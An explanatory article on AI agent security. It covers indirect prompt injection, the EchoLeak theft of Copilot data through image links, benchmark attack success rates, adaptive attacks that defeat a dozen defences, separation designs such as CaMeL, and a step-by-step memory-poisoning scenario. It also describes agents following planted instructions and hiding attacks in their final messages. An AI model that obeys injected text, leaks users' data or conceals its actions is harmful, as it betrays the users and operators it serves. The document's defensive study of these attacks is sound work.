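# What raises the risk of an AI agent: untrusted input, persistent memory, delegation, MCP connections and unattended operation

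## What an AI agent is and how outsiders can steer it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling software tools to complete a task. A plain chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent asked to fix a software bug opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again, without anyone scripting those steps in advance. Agents also browse the web, sort email and answer customers. The term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue goals on a user's behalf.

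Security specialists widely hold that an AI agent is riskier when it reads content that strangers can write, keeps memory between sessions, passes work to other agents, connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, an open protocol for such connections), or runs with nobody watching. Each of these five features is an *amplifying factor*, meaning that it raises the chance that someone exploits a given weakness or the harm that results. They largely amplify one weakness, which comes from the way the agent's loop works.

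### The agent loop

A company might run an agent in its customer support department. Staff enter tickets describing customers' problems. The agent drafts a reply to each ticket, and a staff member checks the draft and sends it. The agent has three tools: one fetches tickets, one fetches customer records and one saves drafts.

1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a text. It contains the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the task, say "draft a reply to ticket 4417". This text goes into the *context window*, the text a model reads before each step.
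2. The model generates more text. If it needs information, that text is a tool call: the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Nothing has happened yet outside the model.
3. The harness recognises the tool call, checks it against whatever rules the company has set, and runs the tool with the permissions that the company gave the agent.
4. The harness adds the result, here the wording of the ticket, to the context window below everything else, and runs the model again.
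5. The model now proposes a lookup of the customer's record, and the cycle repeats until the draft is ready.

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, also describes agents as systems in which software acts on the model's output and returns the results to the model as further context. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides the tools into retrieval tools, which bring information in, and execution tools, which change something outside the model by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. More elaborate agents use one model for planning and another for the individual steps, but follow the same cycle.

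Two properties of the loop matter for security. Ordinary software carries out every action, so the company can block any action the model proposes. And everything a retrieval tool returns enters the same context window as the company's own instructions.

### Why data can act as instructions

Conventional software keeps its instructions separate from the data it works on, but a language model receives both as one stretch of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this matters. The model predicts the most likely next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from material to work on. His example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling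 the model to approve it for interview, the model may well do so.

NIST compares this flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can send commands and data to a database separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. Both accounts can be right, since NIST compares the causes and David C the cures, but the cures matter more to anyone building an agent. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's instructions, or mark outside text as data, and both lower the odds of a successful attack. David C argues that these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make, and he thinks the flaw may never be fully fixed. This is a judgement about current models, and he offers no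 proof of it.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

*Prompt injection* means placing text in a model's context window to override the instructions the model should follow. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the text in. NIST's examples include users who want to get forbidden output or see the operator's hidden instructions.

*Indirect prompt injection* is the planting of instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Researchers had until then assumed that the attacker would prompt the model directly. The paper demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. The attacker needed no direct access to the victim's system and only had to leave text where the application would retrieve it. Text hidden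 from human visitors to a web page was enough to influence Bing Chat when a user had the page open. An attacker can also send the text by email. The demonstrations were qualitative and the systems date from early 2023, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works on a current agent.

Indirect injection also changes who is harmed. NIST points out that the victim is often the user, who has done nothing wrong and may notice nothing unusual. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a stranger's email contains hidden instructions that direct the recipient's email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the stranger.

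The boundary between direct and indirect injection is less clear than the definitions suggest. Greshake and colleagues describe users who paste text from an attacker's website into a chatbot, along with the attacker's instructions. Kim and colleagues count an attacker's additions to an otherwise harmless user input as direct injection, even though the user never intended them. Only staff enter the support agent's tickets, but a busy employee will paste in an email that a customer wrote. To judge exposure, it is more useful to ask who could have written the text than who submitted it. *Untrusted input* therefore means any content an agent reads that someone outside the operator's control could have written.

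Some attacks don't need instructions. An attacker can supply a false value, such as a figure in a financial transaction, which the agent then uses as if it were genuine. Kim and colleagues list this separately as "malicious data injection". Even an agent that perfectly separated instructions from data could be deceived by a customer who claimed to have paid £900 for a £90 item.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

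An outsider who steers an agent can do whatever the agent is allowed to do. In computer security, such an agent is called a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler, the program that turned customers' code into something the machine could run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. The staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could update the statistics, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the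 debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. He proposed issuing *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

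The support agent combines the company's authority with the customer's words in the same way. Suppose the company lets the agent look up every customer record, and a pasted email asks for the address on somebody else's account. The lookup works because the agent has the authority, even though the customer does not. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and the contrast with Tymshare supports this. Programmers could repair the compiler because they knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the customer's output. A model generates a tool call from its whole context window, with no reliable record of whose words prompted the call.

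*Least privilege* limits the authority itself by giving a program only the permissions its present task needs. The principle is central to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with five cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its examples of excessive permissions include a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. For the support agent, least privilege would mean a lookup tool that returns only the record of the customer named on the open ticket.

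Hardy's story also shows that least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do but doesn't make the deputy any harder to confuse. If Tymshare had let the compiler write only to the statistics file, the bills would have survived, but a customer could still have named the statistics file and ruined it.

Sources disagree on how tightly to limit an agent's permissions. Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of the company's security framework for AI, treats least privilege as an upper bound and recommends that permissions adapt to each query. David C relays a stricter rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A support agent reading a customer's email could then do only what the customer could do, which is safe but rules out much of what companies want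 such agents for. The Frontier Model Forum lists permissions granted and withdrawn with each task as an open research question, partly because they fit badly with recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox.

### Likelihood and impact

If nobody can rule out injection, the remaining options are to make it rarer or less harmful. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its impact, which is how much harm it does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider reversibility as well when classifying an agent's actions. For example, a company can delete a bad draft but may never recover a refund paid to a thief.

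A rough formula helps to show which part a given feature changes:

expected loss = N × p × L

N is the number of hostile texts that reach the agent in a period, p is the chance that the model follows any one of them, and L is the average loss when it does. The chance of at least one successful attack depends on N as much as on p. In an invented example, if 1,000 hostile emails arrive in a year and the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of following each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and p stays fixed, but real attackers adjust after a failure, so p would change.

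In its starting form, the support agent scores low on both counts. Hostile text reaches it only if an employee pastes it in or a customer has typed it into a field of their own record. The worst result is a draft that is misleading or contains another customer's details, and a person has to send it before it can do any harm outside the company. Even so, the six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and an agent that reads customer records arguably goes against that advice already.

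Suppose that the company then extends the agent in five steps.

| Feature | What it means | What the support agent gains | Mainly raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The agent reads content that someone outside the operator's control could have written. | A public inbox | Likelihood |
| Persistent memory | The agent stores text or data in one session and reads it in later ones. | Memory of past customers | Both |
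| Delegation | The agent passes part of its work to another agent, which acts with its own permissions. | A billing agent that handles refunds | Impact |
| MCP connections | The agent discovers and calls outside tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol. | A third party's MCP server | Both |
| Unattended operation | The agent runs with no person approving or watching its actions as they happen. | Overnight running | Impact |

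Kim and colleagues support much of this sorting. In their analysis, open input sources, memory and third-party tools widen the attack surface, while the data an agent can reach and the actions it can take determine how bad a breach is. A public inbox is the clearest example, because it expands the agent's untrusted input from the occasional pasted email to anything anyone on the internet sends, while the agent's permissions stay the same.

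Memory belongs in both columns because a planted entry remains after the message that brought it is gone. The Frontier Model Forum calls persistent memory an "accelerant" for other risks, since an agent can keep acting on a false premise for a long time. MCP connections belong in both columns too, because a connected tool returns text into the context window, which gives outsiders another way to steer the agent, and lets the agent do something it could not do before.

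Delegation is harder to classify. For the system as a whole, it mainly raises impact, because text that steers the support agent can now affect the refund budget. For the billing agent alone, it also raises likelihood, because that agent now takes requests influenced by customers' emails.

The sources differ on how unattended operation affects risk. Google ties an agent's autonomy to the severity of a failure, whereas the six agencies write of a greater risk that insecure actions occur at all. Kim and colleagues do not include unattended operation among their seven design dimensions. Whether it raises likelihood or only impact depends on which event is counted. A reviewer at the end of the process does not affect whether the model follows a planted instruction, which is what p measures, but may well stop the refund. The table is based on whether the model follows the instruction, so it lists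 the missing reviewer under impact. If it were based on completed refunds, the missing reviewer would belong under both likelihood and impact.

The features also interact, as a hypothetical case in the agencies' guidance shows. An organisation's agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent, still relying on the old authorisation, calls account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time. The agent is poorly isolated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker reaches those too and manipulates payments.

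## Untrusted input from the internet

The support agent's first extension is a public inbox. Once the company connects the agent to the address on its website, anyone can write to it directly, as often as they like and at almost no cost. This raises N, the number of hostile texts that reach the agent, in the formula above.

### How strangers' text reaches an agent

Email is the most obvious channel for untrusted input, because anyone who knows an address can write to it. Browsing agents read web pages, including comments, reviews and adverts that the site's owner didn't write. Office agents open CVs, invoices and shared documents. Coding agents read repositories, where outsiders can report bugs and propose changes. Agents that read tickets see text written by customers, even though the ticket system looks internal.

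*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios built for a public red-teaming competition, in which participants attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each scenario placed the hostile text somewhere an attacker could plausibly write. For coding agents, this meant code comments, configuration files and the descriptions attached to proposed changes. For agents that use business tools, it meant fields such as "message" and "review" in the data a tool returns, and for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, it meant sidebars and adverts. In many of these cases, a trustworthy system delivers the hostile text. For example, a shop's own database returns the review, so a rule to trust that database would let the injection in.

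Attackers can also plant text that an agent stores for later sessions, or hide text in a tool's description. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) reports on a scan by the vendor Ox Security, which found injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had already flagged as suspicious.

### EchoLeak, from planting to theft

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email from a stranger could make it leak confidential data. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and Ravia (2025) published their account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack's four stages in detail.

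1. **Planting.** The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like an ordinary business request to a human recipient, so Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions lets it through.
2. **Retrieval.** Later, the employee asks Copilot about something sensitive. Copilot searches the mailbox and files, and the attacker's email enters the context window beside internal documents.
3. **Steering.** The model follows the email. It picks out sensitive details and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer, without mentioning the email. A filter should have removed outside links, but it didn't recognise the link format that the attacker had chosen.
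4. **Theft.** The employee's app tries to load the image, and the request carries the data with it. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains. One approved Microsoft Teams service, however, would fetch any address on request, and it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't click anything. The attack worked even though Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, because the software that displayed its answer sent the data.

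Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, it scored 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale for software flaws. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to steal data from a production system. This slightly overstates the case, because Microsoft found no evidence that anyone outside the research team had used the flaw. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He also called it an example of the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

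The support agent is open to the same attack. Suppose a stranger emails the public inbox to complain about a late parcel and includes hidden instructions. The agent fetches the email as a ticket, follows the instructions, looks up another customer's record and saves a draft containing an image whose address includes that customer's phone number. When a staff member opens the draft to check it, the browser loads the image and sends the number outside the company before anyone has read the draft. The check meant to stop bad drafts from going out therefore triggers the leak. The company could prevent this particular leak by displaying drafts as plain text, a simple fix that works even if the model follows every injection it reads.

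### How common planted instructions are

Hostile text is easier to study on the public web than in private inboxes, which outsiders can't inspect. Google's April blog post *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages each. The researchers searched for typical phrases, such as ones addressed to any AI reading the page. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it looked out of place in its document, and people reviewed the results. This filtering was necessary because most of the raw matches were harmless, many of them from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

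Most of the remaining injections were not criminal. Google found pranks meant to change an AI assistant's tone, guidance on how to summarise a page, and attempts to make assistants recommend a particular business. Some site owners wanted to keep agents out, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were designed to steal data, and others to make the agent delete the files on its user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands it examined were unlikely to work, and it saw no significant use of the better theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

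Google repeated the search on several snapshots and measured a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts or rate per million pages, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The figure supports Google's claim of growing interest, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely its agent is to meet a hostile page.

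The method probably undercounts skilled attackers too, because it searches for known phrases. The EchoLeak email worked because it avoided them. Common Crawl also skips most social media and everything behind a login, and it contains no private email, so the study couldn't examine inboxes like the support agent's.

### How often an injection works

An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded, or roughly 3%. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using business tools (4.8%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Gray Swan, a security company, ran the competition with government institutes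 and several of the developers whose models were attacked.

These rates may be too high for a real deployment, because participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. A stranger writing to the support agent has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

These rates may also be too low, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final message concealed it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, and in about half of those cases its final message did not conceal the attack. The 16% figure is the better guide if nobody reads the final message.

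The models in that competition date from 2025. In July 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on the testing of a new model, for Claude Opus 5. It reports results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan's testers had collected and that transferred well between models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the success rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. Among models from other developers, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 16.5%.

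Anthropic ran this comparison itself and has an interest in the result. Gray Swan also gives participating developers the competition attacks on their own models, so a good score may partly reflect that a developer has learned the same attackers' habits. OpenAI publishes a different measure. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports the company's October score of 97.13% for its newer model on indirect injection, compared with 99.99% on direct injection. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. Nobody can compare this score with Gray Swan's numbers without OpenAI's attack set.

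The attack success rate for the same model varies so much between tests that a single figure means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan benchmark, in which a single "very strong" attack worked 4.7% of the time. In Anthropic's own tests of browser agents, the rate without added safeguards was 8.0%.

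How often attacks succeed depends on the agent's setting as well as on the attack. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, the success rate was 0% in a constrained coding environment and 17.8% for a single attempt when the model operated a graphical interface. The Opus 5 card reports a wider gap for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, with rates of 0.45% in coding and 29.7% in a browser, both without safeguards. Those two tests used different attackers, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the setting. Still, a company that chooses a model for a browsing agent based on its coding score could badly underestimate the risk.

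A buyer also cannot assume that a more capable model is safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between models' robustness and their scores on a hard science exam. They think a model's family and training matter more.

Most of these tests use constructed scenarios, while deployed agents have their own harnesses and filters and work on long tasks. The security vendor PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, several AI companies are now sponsoring a public bug bounty on production agents, which should give a better idea of what attackers can do to real products.

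### What happens when the attacker tries again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

(1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker can make those 100 attempts for free if an inbox accepts unlimited email.

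System cards now often report both single and repeated attempts, so the formula can be checked. The predictions below come from applying it to each published single-attempt rate. The rates for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 are without added safeguards, but Anthropic tested GPT-5.6 Sol through that model's public endpoint, which may include some.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts (k) | Formula predicts | Measured | Source |
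|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) | Anthropic |
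| Opus 5, browser | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 9% (11 of 129 scenarios) | Anthropic |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, sometimes by a lot, probably because the published rate averages scenarios that differ greatly. Suppose that in ten of 100 scenarios each attempt works 10% of the time, and in the other 90 no attempt ever works. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts at each scenario will break 63% of them. They will actually break almost exactly ten scenarios, because more attempts can't help where the chance is zero.

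The graphical-interface test of Opus 5 shows a similar pattern. Its 0.54% amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk an operator faces. Depending on how the agent is set up, repeated attacks will either keep failing or succeed quite soon, and the operator may not know which until somebody tests that set-up.

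Attackers also learn from earlier attempts, so later attempts can be more likely to succeed than they would be if each were independent. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, and at least half worked again against the Claude and GPT models. An attacker might therefore need hundreds of emails to find one that works on the support agent, but the next copy of that email could have an even chance of working. Successful attacks can also work on other models. One family of near-identical attacks, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model.

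This matters most where many companies run the same model. A thousand support agents running one model share a weakness, so an email that works on one is likely to work on many others on the same day. If each agent had a 1% chance of following the email, the formula would treat those chances as independent. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, but that helps only if the operator keeps and checks a record of failed attempts.

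### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A defence may stop most old attacks only because its designers had seen them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against *adaptive* attackers, who know or probe the defence and revise their text until it works. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported near-zero success rates for *static* attacks, which are fixed collections of known texts.

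The researchers built automated attackers that repeatedly proposed texts, scored them by their effect on the defended system, and revised the promising ones. One version trained a language model on the scores through reinforcement learning, another used a language model to mutate the best texts, and a third used the target model's gradients. The researchers also recruited more than 500 people for an online competition. They chose the attack that seemed most promising for each defence, gave attackers ample computing power, and checked successful attacks by hand.

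The defences fell into four groups. Prompting defences mark some of the text as trusted or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Filters are separate classifiers that inspect text before or after the model handles it. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden test, such as checking whether the model still carries out a dummy task after reading the suspicious text.

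| Group | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% (as low as 1% with static attacks) |
| Prompting | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% (2% with static attacks) |
| Training | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
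| Secret knowledge | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output, so the other ten of the 12 results bear directly on injection. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure. The researchers also compared the automated search with human participants on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

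These attackers were arguably better equipped than real ones. For the filters, the search program received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which no stranger emailing the support agent would see. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on rented hardware was never secure. This is a convincing standard for claims of robustness, but it is less useful for estimating how many attacks a cheap filter will stop in ordinary use. They accept this, and describe detectors as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

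Reddy and Gujral's first recommendation after EchoLeak is to keep outside text apart from trusted text, for instance by wrapping the outside text in tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. Adaptive attacks beat Spotlighting, a similar defense, more than 95% of the time, which counts against this standard advice.

### What later training and filters achieved

Training has improved since. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on work at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology that helps explain why earlier attempts generalised badly. The researchers used two automated attack tools on the same small model, then retrained one copy of it on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from one tool and 4,282 from the other. The worst of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded in 19 of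 40 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, and in 11 against the model trained on the smaller one. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition. An attack tool that finds one working trick tends to reword it thousands of times, so the model learns to resist a few tricks very well.

Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Many of the figures in this field come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 70 tools for work such as office tasks and messaging. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because simple attacks already worked on them. This is far below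 the 96% that Nasr and colleagues measured for MetaSecAlign, though the test was small and used small models.

Commercial models show similar gains, though not steadily. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards and with extended reasoning on, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 3.7% on its successor, Opus 5. The rate was 0.93% on Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a different line.

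Anthropic's "auto mode" filters attacks with a probe that inspects what tools return and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in the browser test fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, a single successful attack, and no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on this result, but also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

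Zero successes in 129 scenarios is good evidence of a low success rate in that test, but it is statistically compatible with a weakness in up to about 2% of similar scenarios. The attackers were professionals, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they could tune their text against auto mode itself, as Nasr and colleagues did against the filters they broke. The company's coding test gave an automated attacker 200 attempts per scenario, with the probes on but no classifier for outgoing calls. The attacker still succeeded against Opus 5 in four of 40 scenarios.

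The two layers, a probe and a classifier on outgoing calls, also check different things. The probe has to recognise hostile language, which an attacker can disguise in many ways. The classifier checks the action, and sending a customer's record to an unknown address looks suspicious however the email requesting it is worded.

Filters can also prevent an agent from finishing its work, because blocking a document blocks the user's data in it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, on AgentDojo, a detector cut the share of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.9% to 32.0%, while repeating the user's request raised it to 69.9%. In the PIPETTE study, an agent behind PromptGuard resisted one attack slightly better than the retrained agent, but finished only 16.2% of its users' tasks. PIPETTE itself caused no such loss, and the retrained model completed 65.0% of tasks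 when nobody was attacking it, up from 61.9% before retraining. Some of the loss under attack comes from the benchmark, since the injected text in a few AgentDojo tasks overwrites information that the agent needs. But the support agent would face a milder form of the same problem, because a filter that discards every odd-looking email will discard some genuine complaints. For example, an angry customer who writes "ignore my last message" is easy to mistake for an attacker.

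### Designs that separate instructions from data

These methods all try to make the model, or a classifier beside it, better at spotting attacks. The alternative is to design the system so that a model that reads strangers' text can't choose what happens next. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, call for such designs because the same attacks worked across so many models. They point to design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published in 2025.

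The simplest patterns restrict when the model makes decisions. An agent can choose from a fixed menu of actions and never see the results, or it can plan its sequence of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. A support agent with a fixed plan might always fetch the ticket, look up the customer named on it and save a draft. A hostile email could corrupt the draft's wording, but it couldn't add a second lookup.

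*Dual-model designs* use a privileged model that sees the user's request and controls the tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model never reads that text. Ordinary software stores and passes on the quarantined model's output, which the privileged model can refer to but not see. For the support agent, the quarantined model would read the email and return an order number and a type of complaint.

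This protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. If the plan is to send a document to the address in an email, whoever wrote the email still chooses the address. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, addresses this by having the privileged model write its plan as a program. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks that record against the operator's rules before every tool call. A rule might forbid sending customer data to an address that came from an email. This resembles Hardy's remedy for the Tymshare compiler, because authority depends on where a request came from rather than on who carries it out.

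Such a guarantee is only as good as the rules and the interpreter, but it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested didn't include CaMeL or any other defence that works this way, so their results don't show whether separation withstands attacks. CaMeL also doesn't protect against false information, such as a customer's lie about the price of an item.

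CaMeL is less flexible than an ordinary agent, which can look at a tool's result before deciding what to do with it. CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles the result before it has seen one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, the agents reached a reasonable completion rate on both benchmarks, one of them based on AgentDojo, only after the researchers had added a full description of each tool's output format. The original evaluation of CaMeL had needed similar descriptions. The researchers regard writing them as a modest, one-time job. It probably is for a company with three tools of its own, but it is harder with dozens of tools that other people maintain and change.

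Open-ended requests are a more basic difficulty. Nobody can plan how to "deal with whatever this email asks for" before reading the email, and most of a support agent's work is of this kind. A company could sort emails into a dozen known types, write a safe plan for each, and leave the rest to staff. This would make the agent less capable, but it might be a sensible choice for many businesses.

Vendors' public accounts of their products still centre on layers of filters and training. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's defences as hardened system prompts, Spotlighting and a detection product called Prompt Shields. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which tracks the flow of information through an agent so that fixed rules, rather than a model's judgement, block injections. The article doesn't say which products use it. Reddy and Gujral write that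 after EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly gave customers a cruder form of separation, the option to stop Copilot from drawing on external communications in some contexts. That restriction is workable for an assistant that handles internal documents, but not for a support agent whose job is to answer outside email.

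## Persistent memory

The support agent's second extension is persistent memory. Until now, the agent has started each ticket with an empty context window, so any hostile text disappeared when the session ended. The company now lets the agent keep notes so that a customer who has complained twice about the same kettle doesn't have to explain the problem again. With persistent memory, one hostile email can also affect tickets that arrive months later.

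### Forms of memory

Products use the word "memory" for several mechanisms, which differ in who can change them and in when their contents reach the model.

| Form | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved user facts, such as a preferred language | The user, the model through a memory tool, or a separate program that monitors the conversation | In every session, or when a fact seems relevant |
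| Conversation summaries | The model, when the context window fills up or a session ends | In later sessions, in place of the full conversation |
| Searchable records of past tasks | The memory software, usually after every session | When a search finds records similar to the new task |
| Instruction and configuration files | The user, the agent, and any program that runs under the user's account | At start-up, before the user has typed anything |

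Outsiders can influence these stores without direct access to them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent comes to write a memory. It may follow an explicit request to remember something, apply a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, summarize a long conversation, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In all four cases the model works from its context window, which may contain a stranger's email.

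Stored procedures are the most dangerous target, because the agent carries out their steps instead of just considering them. HERMES, one of two open-source agents that Dash and colleagues studied, also revises its procedures after using them. It treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so later versions of a procedure can build on a step that an attacker supplied.

### From one email to many sessions

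*Memory poisoning* means getting false facts or instructions into persistent memory so that they affect later sessions. An attack on the support agent could work like this.

1. **Entry.** A stranger emails the public inbox about a late parcel and mentions in passing that the courier has moved its claims page to a new web address. The stranger owns that address.
2. **Writing.** The agent drafts an ordinary reply. When the session ends, the memory software picks out facts that may be useful again and stores the new address among them.
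3. **Dormancy.** For weeks nothing happens. Staff close the ticket and may delete the email.
4. **Retrieval.** A genuine customer reports a late parcel. The software searches the memory for similar cases and adds the stored address to the context window.
5. **Action.** The agent drafts a reply that directs the customer to the stranger's page, which asks for card details. The staff member who checks the draft sees a polite and relevant answer.

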